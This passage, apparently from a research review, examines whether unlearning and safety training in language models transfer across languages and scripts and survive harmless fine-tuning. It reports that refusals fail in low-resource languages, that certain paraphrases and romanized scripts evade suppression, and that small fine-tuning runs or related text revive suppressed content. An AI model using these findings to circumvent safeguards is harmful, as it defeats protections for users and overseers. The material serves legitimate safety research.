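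GradDiff's suppression carried over most to other languages. Its average is above 100 percent, but about a quarter of the access remained in its worst language, so it must have pushed the answers well below the reference in some languages and not far enough in others. Its gradient-ascent term can be expected to cause this kind of overshooting.

Suppressed content often remained most accessible in low-resource languages such as Kamba and Wolof. But after RMU, it was most accessible in Russian in 27 of 70 models and in English in 10. A developer who trains in one language can't assume that the gaps will be limited to low-resource languages.

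The language of the answer also matters. SimNPO's removal averaged 91 percent when the question was in another language but the model had to answer in the training language, and 82 percent when both were in another language.

### The same Hindi question in two scripts

People often type Hindi in Latin letters instead of its usual Devanagari script. Switching scripts can change nearly all the tokens of a question while keeping its language, grammar and meaning. Skow and colleagues used romanized Hindi questions, with answers in Devanagari, to train a model to forget. One question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, mainly writes in.

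| Script of the question | Probability of the answer before | Probability of the answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized | 0.538 | Less than 0.001 |
| Native | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Both rows have the same Hindi answer. Training made that answer almost impossible after a romanized question but only slightly less likely after one in native script. Having the same answer tokens was not enough for the suppression to transfer, presumably because the model reaches the answer through different internal states depending on the question's script.

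The pattern held for other questions too. Across 16 training runs, half with romanized questions and half with native-script ones, suppression was much stronger when the test used the same script as the training. The difference corresponds to a factor of more than 400 in the answer's probability with SimNPO, and nearly 4,000 with RMU.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that script also affects transfer between languages. They made Llama 3 forget the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark in English, then tested it in Hindi. They counted forgetting as successful if forget quality exceeded 0.1. It was 0.174 in romanized Hindi and 0.040 in native script. In Aya-23, forget quality was also higher for Chinese in Latin letters than for Chinese characters.

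### Which English paraphrases get through

The same benchmark covers 25 ways of paraphrasing an English question. To rank types of paraphrase, Skow and colleagues compared two paraphrases of the same question and recorded which one led to a higher probability for the right answer. When SimNPO was used for the forgetting, paraphrases that changed a modal verb (a word like "can" or "might") won 67.6 percent of these comparisons. Paraphrases that moved information into a subordinate clause won 58.8 percent, and those that changed the type of sentence, for example from a question to a command, won 58.1 percent. Changes of word order came last among the nine types ranked, at 41.7 percent.

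Modal-verb paraphrases had already won 77.7 percent of comparisons before any forgetting, and their lead shrank afterward, so their top place is less alarming than it looks. Only 28 questions had such a paraphrase. The other two leading types rose from about 54 percent to more than 58 percent, which makes them better candidates for wordings that the suppression misses. In one example, the model still gave an author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me", but 0.621 when it began with "What is".

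### Facts that a model has learned in several languages

The models in the tables above, from the 174-language benchmark, had learned each fact in a single language. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) instead taught the TOFU facts in ten languages at once to Aya-Expanse, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model. They then used one of those languages to make it forget the facts about two authors. The table shows the probability of the right answer in seven of the languages when the forgetting used English.

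| Test language | Before forgetting | Retrained reference | After GradDiff | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

These results put average residual access in the nine other languages at more than 80 percent after NPO and about half after GradDiff. After GradDiff in English, the model credited the fictional writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti with a made-up award when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger gap between languages in Qwen2.5-7B, where forgetting in English lowered a recall score by 93 points in English but by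 only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian.

Further runs by Skow and colleagues suggest why much less forgetting carried over here than in the 174-language benchmark. They taught models the facts in six languages and applied SimNPO in just one. On average, the models kept 72 to 88 percent of their access to the facts in the other five. The same method had left only 18 percent when the model had learned the facts in a single language. A model that learns a fact separately in six languages apparently acquires several partly independent ways of producing it. Similarly, models that saw a fact in several English wordings were harder to make forget it. Real facts about well-known people appear on web pages in dozens of languages, so the results for six and ten languages are probably the better guide to them.

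### Stereotypes in the same ten languages

Farashah and colleagues also tried to suppress a broad behavior in the same model. They wrote multiple-choice questions about national stereotypes, such as one that describes a person as wealthy and asks where the person comes from. Training penalized choosing the stereotyped nationality and encouraged choosing "Unknown". After training in English only, the model chose stereotyped answers substantially less often in all ten languages, with both a gradient-based method and NPO.

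This is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of target because the model and the languages were the same, although the training differed slightly. For the stereotypes, the model was trained toward a safe answer, "Unknown", that was available in every question. It could have learned to choose "Unknown" in general without learning anything about stereotypes. Farashah and colleagues had seen this happen, and to prevent it they added a term that kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary questions.

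### Disagreements about which languages transfer

Farashah and colleagues argue that how far forgetting spreads depends on both a language's resources and the similarity between languages. Syntactic distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in grammar, was the best predictor in their data, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for only 12 to 16 percent of the variation. Lizzo and Heck put more weight on resources. They found that forgetting in English carried over to other languages better than the reverse, and attribute this to the larger share of English in the models' training data.

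The two studies also differ on whether forgetting transfers better into English or out of it. In one of Farashah and colleagues' experiments, forgetting in Russian lowered the probability of the English answers to 20 percent of its earlier value, while forgetting in English lowered the probability of the Russian answers only to 38 percent. Lizzo and Heck's evidence for the opposite pattern is weaker. With Llama 3, for instance, forget quality was 0.197 from English to Spanish and 0.182 from Spanish to English. These are p-values, so we can infer little about the size of the effect from such a small gap.

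Of the methods they compared, only UNLEARN, their own, passed the threshold in a language other than the training language. It works by removing certain directions from the model's parameters. The other methods also failed when training and testing were both in English, where NPO reached 0.029 on Llama 3, so the change of language was not the only obstacle. It clearly made things worse, though, as NPO reached only about 10⁻¹³ in Spanish.

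Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. Lizzo and Heck found better transfer in Llama 4 than in Llama 3, and in Magistral than in the older Mixtral. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, Qwen2.5 generally forgot more in high-resource languages on one measure, but that result concerns the languages used for training, not those left out. For toxicity, Neplenbroek and colleagues found no significant link between transfer and either grammar or language family. None of these simple properties of a language predicts transfer well enough for developers to rely on.

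### Choosing the languages to train in

Skow and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, training in every language, on the models that had learned the facts in six languages. Another language model judged the models' written answers.

| Languages used for forgetting | Answers that fully revealed the fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
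| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Training in all six languages produced the strongest suppression, but about one answer in six became gibberish. Translating into hundreds of languages would also be expensive. Skow and colleagues therefore propose COVER, a method for choosing a few training languages that should cover the rest.

It needs only harmless questions, translated into each candidate language. For a training language s and another language t, take the similarity between the model's internal states for a question in s and for its translation in t. Subtract the similarity to the closest question in t that means something else. The average over many questions is the margin M(s, t), which is large when the model recognizes translations as equivalent. A set of training languages S then gets the score

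F(S) = average over languages t outside S of [the largest M(s, t) for any s in S]

Each language outside the set is thus scored by its best match within the set. The full version of COVER also uses the results of earlier forgetting runs. For Tiny Aya and Qwen3, it selected the same languages as this simple score in one test on TOFU authors and one on news articles. On another set of documents, it selected different languages for Qwen3, which left less access to the material to be forgotten.

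In a test with English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, choosing three languages this way reduced the access left in the other three by 7.8 to 27.3 percent, compared with the average of all possible sets of three. For Tiny Aya, in the more favorable of two tests, the access left fell from 39 to about 28.5 percent. The gains were smaller on real news articles. When the prompt was the start of an article, they were 6.1 percent for an Aya model and 2.6 percent for a Qwen model. In another test, about a quarter of the written answers still revealed the whole fact, even with the chosen languages.

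Lizzo and Heck found that, whichever language they excluded from training, forgetting in it improved when they trained on all the others instead of just one. *μ²-Bench* reports that LingTea, a method designed for multilingual forgetting, outperformed other methods by a wider margin in languages left out of training than in those included.

### Refusals in low-resource languages

Refusing harmful requests is also a broad behavior, but it has transferred to other languages less reliably than the reduction in toxic text. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which refusal training transferred poorly, even to Chinese. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, still finds that safety training in high-resource languages often loses its effect in others. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier result that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful outputs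 by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave the same harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B in five languages. The model complied with 4.9 percent of them in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. These figures include every reply that wasn't a refusal, even useless ones, so they overstate the danger. In Belarusian, for example, the attack success rate was 16 percent. But the gap between English and Tajik shows that the model has clearly not learned to refuse these requests regardless of language.

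A model has to recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse on those grounds. Ivanova found that the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts formed fairly distinct groups in English, less distinct ones in Belarusian, and heavily overlapping ones in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the direction associated with refusal in English to the model's activations nearly eliminated compliance with harmful prompts in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik.

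Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, obtained similar results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how far harmful prompts moved a model's internal state along the direction that separates harmful from safe prompts in English. The movement was less than 10 percent of that in English for every combination of language and model except Swahili in a Llama model, where it was about 27 percent. They did not measure how often the models refused, so the results suggest a likely problem but don't show how often the models would give harmful answers.

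Transfer can be much better than this. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Gemma-2-9B had an attack success rate of 1.16 percent on one multilingual test after safety training on high-resource languages alone. Qwen3-8B's rate was 5.88 percent on the same test but 23.39 percent on another. Refusal training therefore doesn't always transfer poorly, though it often does to the languages in which models are least capable.

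### Why toxic text and facts behave differently

The best-supported explanation is that languages share internal mechanisms in the model. Li and colleagues changed the activity of a few dozen neurons and saw toxicity change in all 17 languages, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Training data contains a great many insults and threats in many languages, and a model can save capacity by handling them together. An invented author appears in only a few hundred sentences during a short fine-tuning run, so the model may learn little more than which answer follows which question in which language.

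However, facts have a component shared across languages. Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN to separate the parameter directions that several languages had in common from those specific to one. Removing the common directions made the model forget in every language but left it useful, while removing the specific ones affected only that language. If this holds for other models and methods, the problem with ordinary negative training is that it can reduce the loss by changing only the language-specific part.

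The two kinds of experiment also differ in difficulty. A toxicity test accepts any inoffensive continuation, and nothing penalizes the model for becoming milder in general. In a TOFU test, the model must forget facts about some authors and keep very similar facts about the rest, so training discourages broad changes. DPO also trained the detoxified models to prefer a harmless continuation, whereas the methods for forgetting facts usually provided no alternative answer. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because training on the harmless continuations alone increased toxicity.

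The same account fits refusals if it matters where in the model training acts. The neurons Li and colleagues found help choose the next word, and many languages share them. Refusal first requires understanding the request, and Qwen2.5 understood requests poorly in Bashkir and Tajik. However, the choice of languages exaggerates the contrast. The toxicity scorer Li and colleagues used covers only high- and mid-resource languages, so their results give no reason to expect that English training would make a model less toxic in Tajik.

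## Does a suppressed harmful behavior stay suppressed after harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and companies routinely use it to make chat models better at particular jobs, such as answering customers or writing database queries. This training doesn't reward insulting people or helping them build weapons, but models often become more willing to do these things afterward. The effect ranges from almost nothing to a near-total loss of refusals.

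### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this in two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful instructions, a test now known as HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4 score the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

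Training on Alpaca raised the share of responses with the worst score from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. In further runs on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to a bigger increase, but more passes through the data did not always. Qi and colleagues suspected this was because overtrained models became worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories.

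### Measurements on newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Training on 100 examples took just 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20). They trained either all the parameters or a LoRA adapter. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI and, as a check for general damage, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 percent.

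| Model and parameters trained | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapters | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapters | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

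Full training on 5,000 examples left Llama barely better than guessing on MMLU, so no sensible developer would use that model. The Qwen result is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because after 100 examples Qwen's attack success rate rose by 56 percentage points while its MMLU score fell by less than 5.

Guo and colleagues gave some copies of Llama extra training on 256 or 10,000 safety examples, which brought the attack success rate down to zero. After full training on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7 percent for the copy trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6 percent for the copy trained on 10,000.

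In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that narrower training data did less damage. They trained three models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems or on a larger set of database queries, then tested them on HEx-PHI requests.

| Model | Before | Mathematics, 5 passes | Mathematics, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
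| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

In this study, longer training always made the models less safe. The starting figures depend heavily on the judge. The same Llama model began at 1.5 percent in this study, which used the HarmBench classifier, and at 6.2 percent in the previous one, which used GPT-4o mini.

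The random seed also affects how many unsafe requests a model fulfills after fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run five times with different seeds. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with adapters on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, about 229 updates per pass, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially in every combination of model and data. But after four passes through Dolly, two Llama runs that differed only in their seed could end at 73 and 82 percent. A gap of a few points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

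Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the download pages of the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

There is little evidence on toxic text, and some of it comes from the same study. It used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of responses that complied with requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of Mistral's responses. Llama also complied more often after this training, but the average toxicity of its responses changed much less. For example, when asked for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a weak remark about the economy, which still counted as compliance. Measuring only compliance can therefore overstate how much toxic language returns.

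### Cases in which the behavior survived

Adapter training on 100 examples left both of Guo and colleagues' standard chat models slightly safer, and Qwen was still at 9.1 percent after 5,000. But the Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples went from zero to 24.5 percent after adapter training on 100 Alpaca examples.

Fraser and colleagues found a second case when they kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with Llama's own, and trained Llama on the result. It became far less harmful than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was safer than the starting model after one pass, though slightly less safe by the end of training. Evidently, fine-tuning does little harm by itself, and most of the damage comes from moving the model toward text it would not have written.

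OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also became less harmful after fine-tuning on either dataset. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service and saw a safety evaluation in the log, so they suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. The result shows that a provider can offer fine-tuning without the usual loss of safety, but it is weak evidence of how well the model's original safety training survived.

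### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Suppression may be fragile because safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. A model that opens with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, so training can reduce harmful answers by changing little more than the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this a shortcut and argues that it underlies many weaknesses, including the loss of safety in fine-tuning. Instruction data like Alpaca trains the model to start answering immediately. If the model then stops opening with a refusal when a request is harmful, little else prevents it from giving a harmful answer.

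*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its untuned predecessor on harmful questions and picks out the 50 tokens on which the two models' confidence differs most. These tokens need not all come at the start of a response, but the result also suggests that safety depends on a small part of what the model writes.

Guo and colleagues tested how much the opening of a response matters. They took the two Llama models that had lost their extra safety training and made each response begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the model that had seen 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the one that had seen 256. No parameters changed, so much of the ability to refuse must have survived. But the model that had seen 256 examples still complied with about a third of the requests, so it had lost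 more than the tendency to open with a refusal.

Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for models that reason before answering. It measures depth by comparing the model before and after safety training at each position k in a response:

D(k) = average of Σᵥ π_after(v) log [π_after(v) / π_before(v)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and D(k) is zero where training has changed nothing. The difference stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety questions, but stayed low on general questions. This measurement can't show whether such a model also keeps its refusals for longer.

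### Small changes that are easy to undo

Another possible explanation is that safety training changes the parameters only slightly, leaving the abilities from pretraining in place, so a slight change in another direction can undo it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) cites earlier work in support of this, including evidence that DPO teaches a model to bypass the internal activations linked to toxicity. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes a similar idea, that a safety-trained model's parameters lie in a "safe basin", a region where the model behaves safely, and further training moves them out of it.

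The speed of recovery fits this account. After full training on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A model that had lost the ability to recognize dangerous requests would presumably need many more.

To locate the change, they also estimated how sharply small changes to each layer's parameters affect the probability of a refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer, while the sensitivity for correct answers to science questions rose by a factor of 1.2. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for a refusal still grew toward the final layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

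A third test does little to show where in the network the damage occurred. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. But the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would have this effect wherever the damage was.

The size of the updates can't fully explain the result either. Full training on 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by nearly 14 points, so the updates were not small. The training used a learning rate two and a half times the one in Qi and colleagues' main Llama experiments and much smaller batches, both of which had increased the damage to safety in 2023.

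### Overlapping gradients

Penalizing a harmful answer can suppress others whose gradients overlap with its own. For the same reason, ordinary training on a harmless answer can revive harmful ones that resemble it. For example, a recipe and instructions for making a weapon are both helpful lists of steps, so their gradients may well overlap. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats does the most damage.

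Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients for refusing with those for mathematics and code. The gradients for refusing lay mostly along a few directions, and a single safety example was enough to estimate the main one. The gradients for the harmless tasks spread over many more directions and often pointed partly against those for refusing. Each update that improved the model's mathematics could also weaken its refusals, which would explain why the damage grew with every pass.

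Overlap with harmful examples seems to affect how much safety a model loses in harmless fine-tuning, but choosing examples with little overlap doesn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, and trained Llama on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate reached 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random examples. It reached 66.7 percent when the examples were selected a different way, and in one of the models with extra safety training, the selected examples did more damage than random ones. Overlap could still be the main cause, because the ranking is only relative and even the least similar Alpaca examples may overlap with harmful answers to some degree.

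A low overlap at the start may also not last. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that updates which initially avoid the directions important for safety can later turn toward them, because the gradient changes as the parameters move. Under its assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply that loss by 16. Zhang and colleagues found a much less steep increase in Llama's attack success rate, which had risen by 6.1 points after 5 passes through the mathematics data, 7.9 after 10 and 13.0 after 20. But the theorem does not measure attack success, and its fourth-power law may apply only to an early phase of training.

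### A theory of alignment dynamics

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a formula for how quickly a behavior strengthens or weakens. They track an alignment score S, the average probability across prompts that the model's response meets a chosen standard, such as a judge rating it as safe.

The simplest case has a single prompt and one-token answers. Let a be the model's probabilities for the safe answers, rescaled to add up to 1, and b the same for the unsafe ones. Let p be the share of each answer in the fine-tuning data. One small step of ordinary training then changes the score by approximately

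ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force. It is positive if the training data favors the model's usual safe answers and negative if it favors the unsafe ones. The other two terms form the rebound force, which doesn't depend on the data. It arises because raising the probability of new answers lowers the probability of the answers the model currently favors, especially the most probable ones.

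Suppose that S is 0.9, the data favors neither safe nor unsafe answers, and the unsafe probability is spread evenly over ten answers, so that Σbᵢ² is 0.1. If the model has only one way of refusing, Σaᵢ² is 1 and the bracket equals −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely safe answers, Σaᵢ² is 0.1 and the bracket equals −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, so the model with one refusal loses safety about eleven times as fast.

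For full-length responses, the formula adds up such terms over every token, weighting each by gradient overlaps like those above and by the probability of reaching that position. The first tokens matter so much partly because a particular opening is more probable than any particular long continuation.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe responses to harmful requests from HEx-PHI. One version of the data repeated a single apology, another used ten stock refusals, a third used responses written by another model, and a fourth used those responses rewritten in ten styles, such as witty and poetic. They then trained the models on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. Among models that were equally safe before this second round, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, as predicted.

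All these models had also trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so the harmless data resembled data they had already seen. That may have sped up the loss of safety behavior, but it doesn't explain the differences between the four versions. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and they claim only that their experiments are consistent with the theory.

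The theory also predicts that a lost behavior leaves a trace that makes it easier to relearn. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma safety training and then trained it in the opposite direction until its safety rate returned to its starting level. The log-probability of the safe training responses remained higher than at the start. With the longest safety training, it was −1.04 per token after the reversal, compared with −1.38 at the start, which makes each token about 40 percent more likely on average. The longer the first round of safety training, the faster the model became safe again in a second round. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that 10 examples can restore refusals.

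Huang and colleagues found that models trained on harmful advice returned to normal after a few steps of training on good advice, but became misaligned again faster than they had the first time. They conclude that aligned and misaligned states are both unstable, and that stronger alignment produces a stronger rebound. The formula is less clear on the second conclusion, because the factor S(1 − S) shrinks toward zero as S approaches 1, so a model that is almost always safe may lose safety slowly at first.

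The theory assumes ordinary supervised training on limited data, during which the gradient overlaps stay roughly stable. That may be true of short fine-tuning runs, but Huang and colleagues don't expect it to hold in pretraining, so they restrict the theory to behavior that fine-tuning has installed. That includes refusals, but the ability to write a harmful answer mostly comes from pretraining, and the theory doesn't describe how that ability formed or what it would take to remove it. They also didn't test commercial safety training, which often includes reinforcement learning.

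### Do penalties last longer than refusals?

No study seems to have directly compared how well suppression survives harmless fine-tuning when a model is trained only with penalties on harmful answers and when it is trained only with refusals. A fair test would train one copy of a model each way on the same requests, stop both at the same attack success rate, and then fine-tune them on the same harmless data. The experiments above mostly used released chat models or models trained on safe responses, so their results apply to penalty-only training only by analogy.

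There are reasons to expect the effects of penalties to last longer than those of refusal training. In the ripple-effect study, training that included an NPO penalty blocked harmful answers even when an attacker had already written the opening words, which refusal training often failed to do. If safety is fragile because it depends on those opening words, suppression that works without them should be more durable. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) adds NPO to refusal training for a similar reason, arguing that refusals leave the harmful knowledge available to a sophisticated prompt. But resistance to prompts doesn't establish that the suppression would survive changes to the model's parameters.

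The closest experimental evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who took chat models that already refused harmful requests and removed the parameters most responsible for harmful answers. They then trained the models with adapters for one pass through the Dolly dataset and scored the harmfulness of their responses to HEx-PHI requests.

| Model | Ordinary model after Dolly | Model with parameters removed, after Dolly |
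|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Deleting the source of harmful answers gave protection that lasted through harmless fine-tuning, though the benefit was much smaller in the largest model. However, deletion is more drastic than a negative label, and these models also had their original refusal training.

However, NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely, so training may stop at a state that a few further updates can reverse. Huang and colleagues suggest that their theory also covers gradient ascent and NPO, but not RMU, though they have not tested this extension. If they are right, a model that penalties have reduced to repeating "useruseruser" should return to harmful answers quickly because its set of safe responses is extremely narrow, while a model with many different harmless replies should return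 to them more slowly.

Penalties can also damage a model's existing refusals. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient ascent made a small Qwen model less likely to reveal a secret, but all six training versions moved its refusal behavior further from that of a safety-trained reference. NPO did the same in a slightly larger model, though to a much smaller extent. Developers who use penalties to suppress one behavior should therefore test the model's other refusals before harmless fine-tuning, since the penalties may already have weakened them.

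## Do suppressed facts and passages return after harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on everyday instruction data can weaken a model's refusals because it teaches the model to start answering at once. Restoring a suppressed fact or passage takes more than that, because the model must also produce a particular name, date or sentence that the harmless data doesn't supply. If the exact words return and couldn't have been guessed, they must still have been stored in the model after suppression.

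### Verbatim text from a novel

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them. They took 15 passages of 80 words from this text, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the real second half. The model scored 0.84 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, where identical texts score 1.

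They then suppressed the paragraphs with one of five methods and fine-tuned the resulting model on a short overview of the series and its three main characters. The overview, written by GPT-4, contained none of the excerpt.

| Suppression method | Score after suppression | Score after fine-tuning on the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 0.01 | 0.51 |
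| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The KL term keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's. SCRUB alternates between training the model to diverge from the original model's predictions on the forget set and training it to match them on the retain set.

One prompt stops in the middle of a sentence about letters from Harry's friends. After gradient ascent, the model continued it by repeating "Hed". After fine-tuning on the overview, it finished the sentence word for word. On another prompt, it failed and produced phrases from a different part of the excerpt. The experiment used 15 prompts and a passage that the researchers had deliberately made the model memorize, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with a book from the pretraining data. But nobody could reconstruct J. K. Rowling's sentences from a description of her characters, so the text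 must have survived the suppression.

Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods lower the probability of each token in a passage without breaking the links between tokens. To test this, they trained a model to memorize lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then used gradient ascent until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off right after "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely to follow "Anthony", although it never appeared in the new data. After 17 updates, the model produced the pair for every test prompt if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, for 23 percent of prompts if it had occurred three times, and for none if it had occurred once. A passage that a model has seen many times may therefore be easier to revive.

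### Whether on-topic text works better

The character overview is about the same subject as the suppressed passage, which suggests that fine-tuning on related text helps restore suppressed material. Hu and colleagues found support for this in a test on hazardous knowledge. After gradient ascent, a model answered 24.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions in WMDP correctly, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on general paragraphs about related science raised this to 47.8 percent, and the same kind of text in German raised it to 43.8 percent. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.1 percent.

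A later benchmark from largely the same team, called BLUR (not the unlearning method of that name), sorts fine-tuning texts into three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, these are descriptions of the character, general text about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. The model seemed to recover more when the text was more relevant.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The three sets of text differ in size, and BLUR scored each model after one pass through its set, so models trained on larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss its peak. They therefore trained on every set for the same number of updates, scored the model after each one, and reported the best score.

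Most of the advantage of on-topic text then disappeared. General text on a neighboring subject often restored nearly as much as text about the target, and for Harry Potter even the filler restored about as much as both. Taking the best of several scores exaggerates recovery somewhat, but it does so for all three sets. The result shows that recovery doesn't always require on-topic text. This is compatible with the failure of gibberish in the earlier test, which concerned hazardous knowledge.

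### The same question about other authors

Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the text matters more than its subject. They tested this on TOFU with a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned about all 200 invented authors and was then made to forget ten. They targeted the questions in the forget set that ask for an author's full name, such as the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti).

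They prepared two sets of harmless data. The on-topic set contained the other questions about the same ten authors, such as which awards they had won. The same-form set contained questions that ask for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa. To measure how similar two strings are in form, they used

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, and |s| is the length of string s. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the on-topic set. In one set of runs, the suppressed names returned as follows.

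| Updates | Names recovered, on-topic set | Names recovered, same-form set |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

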